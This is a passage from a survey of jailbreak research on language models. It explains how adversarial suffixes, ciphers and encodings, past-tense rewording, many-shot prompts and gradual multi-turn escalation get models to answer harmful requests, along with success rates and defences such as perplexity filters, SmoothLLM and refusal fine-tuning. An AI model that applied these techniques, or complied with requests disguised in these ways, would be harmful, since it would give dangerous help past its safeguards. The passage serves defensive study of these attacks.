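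### Filters for improbable text

The nonsense that makes a suffix hard for people to find should make it easy for a program to detect. The usual measure is perplexity, which tells how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given those before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. A filter blocks any prompt above a chosen limit.

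A filter that scores the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short suffix in a long prompt. For example, if a prompt had 180 ordinary tokens at a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix at 5,000, its overall perplexity would be only about 35. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a filter that addresses this by moving a window along the prompt and using the highest score it finds, which would be about 5,000 in this example.

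An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the objective, so that the search looks for text that is both effective and probable. In tests reported in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and giving more weight to probable text made the attack stop working. *Don't Say No* (2024) likewise concluded that an attack on a well-trained model such as Llama 2 could not both succeed and keep perplexity low.

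Later work weakened that conclusion. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested defences on a deliberately simple task, stopping a model from writing the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary suffix attacks from natural prompts, but after the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the attack prompts had lower perplexity than natural ones. This doesn't prove that every filter will fail, because getting a model to write one word is easier than getting a useful answer to a dangerous question. Still, a filter that fails at this simple task offers little assurance on the harder one. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) then reported suffixes that take little computation to find, work on many requests and are about as probable as ordinary instructions. It found published perplexity filters insufficient by themselves. The natural wording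 gave no similar advantage against Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that judged the meaning of the model's answer.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, notes that filtering by perplexity alone can also block many harmless prompts. It describes two alternatives that work because suffixes are fragile. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the prompt, which damage the suffix more than the request, and it cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. The other method deletes tokens one by one and runs a safety filter on what remains, so the filter eventually checks the harmful request without its suffix.

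Wertheizer and colleagues tried to remove the shared weakness from the model. They trained five older open models to represent harmful prompts differently from a reference model, without showing them any suffixes. On Mistral, the success rate of transferred suffixes fell from 36% to about 1%. The training helped less against an attack that reworded requests in plain language, which still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50% before. Most of these defences work because suffixes are strange or fragile, so they give little protection against a jailbreak in fluent prose.

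### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of how often suffixes built on open models jailbreak the flagship models of late 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from Hofer and colleagues, who studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They built GCG strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, selected cases where the attack worked, and tried those strings on seven other models.

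The strings still worked 22% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, at 7.7% for strings designed to work across many tasks. This is a steep drop from the 2023 results, and it suggests that publishing a model's weights may mainly put closely related models at risk.

The true rate for jailbreaks could be higher or lower than this comparison suggests. An injected instruction succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific action correctly, which is harder to achieve than a harmful answer. But the agent may have had no reason to refuse an action such as sending an email, so refusal training was not necessarily an obstacle.

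The search methods are improving too. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that GCG succeeds less often on larger open models, but GCG is no longer the best method. In *Claudini* (2026), Anthropic's Claude designed new search programs, one of which lowered the average penalty to 1.85, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Those programs had access to the weights of the models they attacked, so the result doesn't show that their suffixes would transfer.

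An attacker may not need nonsense strings. Hofer and colleagues also had GPT-5 write readable injections and improve them based on the target's responses, a method that requires no access to weights. Against GPT-5, the best of these injections worked 4.7% of the time on average, but over repeated attempts they succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

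## Ciphers, encodings and the past tense

Instead of adding an optimised suffix to a harmful request, an attacker can encode the request or put it in the past tense. This requires no search program or access to the model's weights. Both changes exploit mismatched generalisation, which means that the model can interpret the new form but its refusal training did not cover it.

### Base64 and other encodings

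Wei and colleagues tried to jailbreak GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo with 32 harmful requests. They took half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the rest from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the developers had already worked on these kinds of request. They made the requests in 30 ways and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as when the model had not understood the question.

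GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests (34%) and Claude answered 12 (38%) when both the request and the answer were in Base64, compared with 3% and 0% in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here because it could not follow the instructions. It answered only one request in Base64, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

The attack depended on encoding both the request and the answer. GPT-4 answered 9% of requests when only the request was in Base64, and 6% when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues concluded that the partly written answer influences whether the model refuses, as the agreeable opening did in their stop-sign example.

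Other codes did worse than Base64. Both models could easily read leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols, but GPT-4 still refused 84% of the requests and Claude refused them all. ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, was too hard for the models. Claude's replies to it were unclear 91% of the time and GPT-4's 62%. Base64 seems to have worked because it was different enough from English to escape the refusal training, but the models could still read it.

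Base64 alone failed on most requests. Combining it with tricks that set the model's objectives against each other worked best, getting answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude. On 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the combination reached 93% and 87%. When the researchers let the models choose how to disguise a request, Claude chose Base64 and GPT-4 chose leetspeak in Spanish.

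### Why the stronger model was more exposed

Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models became more capable. They wrote that GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13 but GPT-5 might, and that each new skill of this kind would need its own safety training. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two OpenAI models on a wider range of codes. It used 199 requests on each of 11 subjects from a Chinese safety test, in both Chinese and English.

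The CipherChat method put the whole conversation in code. The model received an explanation of the code and three examples of harmful exchanges written in it, followed by the coded request. People checked a sample of 50 answers per code to see whether they made sense, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were unsafe. The results for English requests about crime were as follows.

| Form of the conversation | GPT-3.5 Turbo: sensible | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: sensible | GPT-4: unsafe |
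|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, with the harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar cipher (each letter moved three places) | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII codes (a standard number for each character) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Role-played cipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

Over all 11 subjects, the unsafe rate with ASCII codes was 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for GPT-4. The table suggests that GPT-4 was more exposed because it understood more, not because its refusals were weaker. In it, about half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in ASCII codes made sense and 37.2% of all its answers were unsafe, so roughly three-quarters of the sensible ones were unsafe. For GPT-4 the share was about two-thirds. These estimates are rough because the share of sensible answers comes from only 50 answers.

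A model can learn to read a code and still refuse harmful requests written in it. In Yuan and colleagues' test, Claude 2 gave sensible answers in ASCII codes 96% of the time, and none of them was unsafe. The test can't show whether Anthropic had trained Claude 2 on encoded requests or whether its ordinary refusal training carried over.

In ASCII codes, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 6.5% without the harmful examples, and to 2.0% with harmless examples in their place. The harmful examples had almost no effect in plain English, so the ASCII attack needed both the examples and the encoding. With Morse code and the Caesar cipher, GPT-4 needed some examples to give sensible answers at all, but they did not have to be harmful. With harmless examples, the unsafe rates were still 39.7% and 25.6% respectively.

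### A cipher that did not exist

The strangest result is in the last row of the table. Yuan and colleagues told the model that it was an expert in an unnamed cipher and that the conversation would take place in that cipher, but wrote the instructions, harmful examples and request in ordinary English. GPT-4 also answered in English, and 70.9% of its answers were unsafe, nearly the same share as with the Caesar cipher.

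When the researchers removed the role from this attack, the unsafe rate fell to 1.0%. Removing the examples instead lowered it to 3.0%. The rate also fell to 1.0% when they kept both but replaced the mention of a cipher with the word "English". GPT-4 did not need to decode anything, so the role must have changed how it responded to a request it could already read.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have a "secret cipher" of their own. They give a few exchanges in which GPT-4 used strings that looked like code, but this is thin evidence because the main test used readable English throughout. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that safety training mostly consists of ordinary conversations, so a model told it is in some other kind of conversation may follow that training less closely. If so, mismatched generalisation can apply to a request's supposed setting as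 well as to its spelling. The attack probably exploits competing objectives too, because it gives the model a role to play and a pattern to continue.

The result varied a lot between models. The same pretence produced unsafe answers 70% of the time from Falcon-Chat, a large open model, but 6% of the time from Claude 2.

### ASCII art

In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) disguised only the words most likely to trigger a refusal, drawing each one as a picture made of keyboard characters. The five models they tested were bad at reading such pictures. The best, GPT-4, identified 25% of single characters and about 3% of short strings. But a model could often guess the hidden word from the rest of the sentence.

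On 50 harmful requests, the attack got answers with the highest possible harm rating 78% of the time from GPT-3.5, 76% from Google's Gemini, 52% from Claude 2, 32% from GPT-4 and 20% from Llama 2. These figures assume the attacker can choose any lettering style. With a single style, the average across the five models fell from 52% to 36%. The main weakness of optimised suffixes is that perplexity filters catch them, but such a filter lowered this attack's average by only two points.

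GPT-4 read the pictures best, yet it was one of the less vulnerable models. When Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to read single characters, its accuracy rose from about 10% to 72%, and the share of its answers given the worst rating fell from 72% to 64%. Being unable to read Base64 protected a model from that disguise, but here reading the disguise a little better seems to have helped the model recognise what it should refuse.

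### The past tense

A past-tense request asks how people did something instead of how to do it. It reads as an ordinary question, with no disguise that a filter could detect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from ten categories into the past tense, with up to 20 rewordings of each. They counted a request as broken if any of its rewordings got a harmful answer. They ran the same test with the future tense. A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

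| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
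| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

GPT-4 judged the answers, except in the column for the stricter judge, Llama 3 70B. The figures depend heavily on the judge, but past-tense requests succeeded far more often than direct ones under both.

R2D2 had been through adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model and trains it on the results, in this case using GCG. It refused fewer direct requests than the other models, and putting requests in the past tense got it to comply with nearly all the rest. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. It was much more resistant to GCG than OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but somewhat less resistant to the past tense. According to the stricter judge, GCG suffixes built on Vicuna succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, while past-tense requests succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on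 GPT-4o.

The o1 models often noted in their reasoning summaries that a request might be harmful, but answered anyway because the question was about history. Many of the answers were vague, however, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought them less useful to an attacker than the success rate suggests. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of these models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of those in the past tense.

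Future-tense requests worked less well than past-tense ones on every model in the table. The researchers suggest that refusal training may include more examples of harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may have learned to treat questions about history as more innocent. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, so readers can't check how the future-tense requests were produced.

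### Twenty tries compared with one

GPT-4o's 88% is a score over 20 tries. Suppose that every try, on every request, had the same chance $p$ of working and that the tries were independent. Then

$$1-(1-p)^{20}=0.88,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.12^{1/20}\approx 0.10.$$

In the experiment, 88 of the 100 requests succeeded within twenty rewordings. If every rewording had the same independent chance of working, that result would imply a chance of about 10% per try. But the first rewording alone worked on 57% of the requests. If every try had an independent 57% chance, the success rate would have passed 88% by the third attempt, and almost every request would have succeeded within twenty.

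The assumption fails because some requests are more likely to work than others. In an invented example, 50 of the 100 requests always work in the past tense, 38 work one time in five, and 12 never work. The first try succeeds on about 58 requests, ten tries succeed on about 84, and twenty on about 88. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found similar success rates, which often levelled off after about ten tries.

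Their results by subject support the same conclusion. For most models, the attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers think the second group contains more telltale words, which a model can recognise in any tense. The attack also struggled with very specific tasks, such as writing a poem in praise of a particular event, which are hard to rephrase as a question about the past.

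For most requests, changing the tense helped an attacker more than repeated attempts did. One past-tense question raised the success rate from 1% to 57%, and nineteen more attempts added 31 percentage points. Some of those 31 points may be false positives, because the judge had twenty chances per request to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers at random, about a third of the requests that never worked would be counted as successes after twenty attempts.

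### Closing the gap, and what it costs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They paired each of 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests with a refusal, mixed these pairs with ordinary conversations, and tested the retrained model on the other 50 requests. They also asked it 100 harmless questions on similar topics to see how many it would wrongly refuse.

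| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense success rate | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A small number of training examples fixed the weakness, which is good evidence that their absence had caused it. But the model that blocked every past-tense attack also refused 22% of the harmless questions. The 2% mix was a better compromise and compares well with Llama 3 8B, which failed to block 27% of the attacks and refused 19% of the harmless questions. The researchers chose harmless questions that were close to the harmful ones, so an ordinary user would see fewer wrong refusals than these figures suggest. They expected more training data to improve the balance.

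This result complicates the unrepaired-cause explanation, because developers could have fixed this gap easily had they looked for it. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the retrained model only on direct and past-tense requests, so their results give no evidence that it would also refuse requests in Morse code. They note that refusal training seems to carry over quite well from English to other languages, and suspect that models represent the same sentence similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. If so, it would be hard to predict which forms of a request the training will miss.

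Researchers have also tried to fix the weakness inside the model. *ASGuard* (2025) identifies attention heads (components that pass information between words) that are active only when a past-tense jailbreak succeeds. Weakening these heads' signals and then retraining the model cut the jailbreak's success rate from 42% to 8%. Weakening the signals alone cut it to 13%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads cut it to 25%, so some of the benefit didn't depend on which heads were weakened.

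### How newer models respond

There seems to be no published test of simple past-tense rewording on the flagship text models of 2026. The closest evidence is *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), which tested three image generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. In one set of results, the rewording alone succeeded 34% of the time on average, and an attack that strengthened the historical setting whenever the model refused averaged 62%. The abstract reports 67% to 100% for the three models, so the figures are a rough guide at best. The future tense was again less effective than the past.

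Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in each of six fixed disguises, including Base64, character ciphers and role-play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Out of almost 47,000 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). At most, about 1% of the requests succeeded in at least one disguise on Opus 4.8, and about 0.2% on Fable 5.

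Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, so the drop from 34% or 38% in 2023 is a little less steep than it looks, but it is probably too large for stricter judging alone to explain. These disguises had been public for years, which gave developers plenty of time to train against them, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new code.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried ciphers they had invented, including one that scrambled the alphabet at random, but the models could not use them even after more than ten examples. They concluded that a letter-by-letter cipher works only if it appeared in the model's pretraining data. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that newly invented ciphers got past the refusals of some recent models, while older models produced only gibberish.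 Wei and colleagues had predicted this pattern for ROT13.

Skilled attackers still use ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced outside testers, and 19 of them involved a cipher. The study measured how well a jailbroken model answers difficult science questions, rather than how often it refuses. A complicated jailbreak can make a model's answers worse because the model has to handle the code as well as the question. Averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%, partly because the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. An attacker who gets a cipher past a strong model's refusals therefore gets better answers than the same cipher would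 produce from a weak model.

Like GPT-3.5 Turbo, small open models often still cannot read encoded requests. None of those tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B could not read Base64 either. Two mid-sized Qwen models could read Base64, and about a fifth of their answers to harmful requests written in it scored above 0.3 on a harm scale from 0 to 1.

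The same limitation is a drawback in a safety filter. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read Base64 can't assess the content of a request written in it. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested the underlying models of two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. WildGuard's model could decode none of the eleven standard codes tested, which included Base64 and the Caesar cipher, and Llama Guard's could decode only ROT13, about 2% of the time. Such a filter could still learn to block anything that looks encoded, but it would then also block programmers' ordinary use of Base64.

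## Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long prompt containing hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The attacker then adds the question they actually want answered, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Yuan and colleagues used the same idea in their cipher prompts, with three harmful examples, but many-shot jailbreaking needs no cipher. Anthropic and academic co-authors made the attack public in April 2024, and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) gives the full results.

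### Long prompts and learning from examples

The attack became practical when models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once, grew larger. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the context window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Users could then ask about a whole book or a large body of code, but attackers also had room for hundreds of dialogues.

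The attack also relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model that reads a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word, even without an instruction to translate or any change to its weights. Anil and colleagues thought that a model learns from the invented dialogues in the same way, and that the task it picks up is to answer whatever the user asks. In Wei and colleagues' terms, this looks like a case of competing objectives, because continuing the pattern conflicts with refusing. Mismatched generalisation may also contribute if refusal training contained few prompts of this length.

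The researchers generated the dialogues with an internal model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The basic attack required a programming interface, since the ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

### What the first tests found

Most experiments used Claude 2.0. In the test closest to real misuse, Anil and colleagues asked the model harmful questions in four categories and used another copy of Claude 2.0 to judge whether it had refused. Its judgments matched human labels about 98% of the time. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

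| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A red team that tried only eight examples would have concluded that the attack did not work. Success rates were still rising at 205 examples, in prompts nearly 70,000 tokens long. The paper's claim that the attack works "consistently" at 256 examples is too strong for violent requests, where the attack still failed most of the time at 205.

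Two other tests went up to 256 examples. In one, the questions were harmless and the invented assistant replied with insults. Claude 2.0 copied the insults more than half the time after about eight examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. The other test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. On the psychopathy questions, around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give the psychopathic answer almost every time. The effect was therefore not peculiar to one company's training, although giving the wrong yes-or-no answer is much less dangerous than explaining how to make a weapon.

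Some members of the team repeated the work with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. The best rival method in HarmBench's published results, which uses one language model to write and revise prompts to attack another, had reached 2%.

An attacker doesn't need examples on the subject they want help with, so even someone who lacks the dangerous knowledge to write accurate examples can use the attack. When the request was about deception, examples drawn from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, while examples of discrimination alone failed. In most other categories, mismatched examples made the attack weaker, but it still became more effective as the prompt grew.

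### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples followed a simple formula:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\right]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, averaged over many questions. A lower value means a more effective attack. On the right, $n$ is the number of examples. The constant $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds examples. The curve never falls below $K$. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with $C$ setting its height and $\alpha$ its steepness.

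This measure can detect progress towards a jailbreak while harmful answers are still too rare to appear in a sample. Researchers can therefore fit the curve on short prompts and estimate how long the attack prompt would need to be. But the formula applies to one particular answer, and a model can comply in many different words, so it does not directly give an attack success rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $K$ is zero and $C$ is 8. With 16 examples the value is $8/\sqrt{16}=2$, a probability of about 14%. Safety training then doubles $C$ to 16. The same prompt now gives a value of 4, or a probability of about 2%, which looks like a big improvement. But an attacker who uses 64 examples gets back to $16/\sqrt{64}=2$. The number of examples needed to reach a value $L$ is

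$$n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

so doubling $C$ multiplies it by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is four when the exponent is 0.5. Four doublings would multiply it by 256. The growth in context windows from 4,000 to a million tokens, a factor of 250, would cancel nearly all of that.

Lowering the exponent helps the defender much more. With $C$ still at 8 but $\alpha$ at 0.1, the attacker would need about a million examples to reach a value of 2. If $\alpha$ were zero, extra examples would make no difference. Raising the floor would also help. A $K$ of 3 would keep the probability in this example below about 5%, however long the prompt was.

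### Harmless tasks and larger models

The same kind of curve appeared in tasks unrelated to safety. The team tested the base model of Claude 2.0 on six sets of questions covering logic, trivia, common sense and similar subjects, and the negative log-probability of the target answer fell as a power law in the number of examples.

Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. They also showed how such a law could arise in a much simplified model that averages information from all its examples. As the number of examples grows, the average becomes more stable, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to $1/n$. They did not check whether real models work this way, and two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons. If the mechanism is shared, removing it would also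 make the model worse at learning from its users' examples.

Larger models might then be more vulnerable, because they tend to be better at in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their exponents were higher. But the paper's appendix reports a different pattern on two harmless tasks for an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights. A formula in which size changes only the floor fitted those results well, so larger models were better at these tasks from the start but did not learn faster from examples. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy test, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task.

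### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues measured the law at several points during ordinary safety training. The training raised $C$, which made harmful answers to short prompts less likely, but it did not lower $\alpha$. They then trained models specifically on many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, rewarding harmless replies, and tested one of these models with up to 30 examples. Again $C$ rose and $\alpha$ stayed about the same. Neither training models to copy good replies nor reinforcement learning, in which another model scores the replies, gave lasting protection. Anthropic wrote that this training had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

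Making an attack require enough extra examples could protect a model with a small context window, because the prompt would no longer fit. But an attacker can shorten the prompt by combining many-shot jailbreaking with other methods. When the team added an agreeable opening to each answer, much as Wei and colleagues had done, the attack succeeded more often at every length tested. Adding an optimised suffix helped greatly when the prompt had no examples, but much less when the prompt was long.

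Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better in one case. On deceptive requests with 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Putting 20 refused questions in front of the prompt reduced this only to 54%, but putting a warning both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, even though the warning was just a few sentences long.

The 2% result is promising, but it covers only one category of request on one model, and Anil and colleagues had not adapted the attack to get around the warning. They also left measuring how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use to later work. A filter that looks for standard speaker labels would be easy to evade. When the researchers replaced those labels, the attack worked at least as well, and tests inside the model showed that it quickly learned what the new labels meant.

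### Warning other developers

Before publishing, Anthropic held a meeting with many other language model developers to explain the attack and what it had learned about defences. It also shared the details confidentially with academic researchers. It had put some defences in place on its own systems by the time it published. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's post names the companies at the meeting or says how long they had to prepare.

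Anthropic said it published the attack because it hoped more researchers would work on a fix. Another reason was that it expected others to find the attack soon, since it was simple and researchers had already published versions with only a few examples. Anthropic also thought it was a good time to deal with the problem, because models then could not yet cause catastrophic harm.

The paper presents the episode as a warning about product updates. Lengthening the context window, a seemingly harmless change, opened a way of attacking models that developers had not explored before release. A team that repeated its old tests on the updated model would have missed the attack, because those tests used prompts short enough to fit in the old window.

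### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) challenged the finding that training leaves the exponent unchanged. Panickssery had also worked on the original paper. The two trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal. Half of the attacks used the model's standard markers for user and assistant, and the other half used invented markers, which an attacker would need if the company running the model removed the standard ones from users' text.

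The curve became much flatter, and on some tests the effect of adding examples disappeared. With 48 examples of insulting the user in the prompt, the original model gave inappropriate replies about 96% of the time and the retrained model under 2%, averaged over two judges. On one set of harmful questions, the rate fell from 45% to 2%. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. It learned a simple number task from examples just as well, so it could still learn in context. However, judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary long conversations.

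Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented markers in their training data. They also suspect that removing the standard markers worked unusually well because such a small model could not understand the new ones. Their longest attacks were short compared with those in the original work. On one set of questions, the model still trended towards harmful answers as the number of examples grew, and they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the context window they reported for the model, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models with up to 128,000 tokens.

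*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether the examples matter in the way Anil and colleagues thought. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, varying the number of examples separately from the length of the prompt. Length mattered more, but in many tests the success rate peaked in fairly short prompts, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

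On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and in some cases meaningless filler text did too. These prompts contained no harmful examples, so it is hard to explain the result as the model learning from examples to answer harmful questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer everything, which could explain the results with harmless dialogues but not with filler. Alternatively, refusal may become less dependable in very long prompts. However, the main experiments also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length, so length alone did not cause all the failures.

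Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, returned to harmful examples and examined their effect inside two small open models. As the number of examples rose from one to 16, the model's internal representation of the same harmful question moved steadily away from those of other harmful questions and towards those of harmless ones. The researchers interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, as if the model had trained on the examples while processing them. The measurements fit this interpretation, but the mathematical derivation supports it less than the paper claims, because the derivation assumes from the start that the examples act like a training step.

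The proposed defence is to add one harmful question and its refusal after the user's question. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Putting the same text at the start of the prompt left the rate at 58.0%. The 2024 results also suggest that position is crucial, since 20 refusals at the start did little, while a warning at both the start and the end greatly reduced the attack's success.

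Newer and larger models resisted the attack better in Chen and colleagues' tests, even without the added refusal. The attack succeeded on about 10% of requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the success rate still rose with the number of examples, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% respectively at 256 examples. The paper is inconsistent about the number of examples behind some of its main results, so these figures warrant some caution. They suggest that the attack had become much less effective on commercial models by 2025 but still worked better with longer prompts.

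AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, could run into a similar problem without an attacker. Anil and colleagues speculated that, within one long session, an agent might learn from the rewards in its environment to behave in ways that override its safety training. They did not test this, and the three later studies examined only deliberate attacks.

Instead of filling a long conversation with invented examples, an attacker can gradually steer it towards a harmful request. In Chen and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, this succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 10.2% for many-shot jailbreaking on the same requests.

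## Gradual escalation over many turns

An attacker who escalates gradually begins with a harmless question and moves towards a prohibited request in small steps, each building on the model's last answer. Researchers at Microsoft published the best-known version, Crescendo, in April 2024. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested it on the leading chatbots of the time and built a program that automates it. Unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker invents the assistant's replies, the model writes them itself, so the attacker needs only an ordinary chat window.

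### How small steps add up

A school's homework assistant may be instructed not to write essays for pupils. A pupil starts with a legitimate question about the main causes of the First World War. The pupil then asks for a few more sentences on one cause, then on the others, and finally asks the assistant to join the paragraphs and add an introduction. The assistant has now written an essay, although no single message asked for one.

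A filter that reads one message at a time would pass all of these requests. The last one doesn't mention the war, because "the paragraphs" refers to text that the assistant wrote. Microsoft ran into this problem when it tried to protect its own products. Keyword searches were not enough, and the harmful pattern showed up only across several messages.

The conversation history helps the attacker because a language model generates each word based on all the text before it, including its own earlier answers, and tends to continue in the same way. Russinovich and colleagues think that recent text has a particularly strong influence, especially when the model wrote it. Each new request also goes only slightly beyond what the model has already provided.

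Gradual escalation has been compared to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small favour makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern well but doesn't explain it, since a person may comply to seem consistent and there is no evidence here that a model has that motive.

### Which parts of the conversation matter

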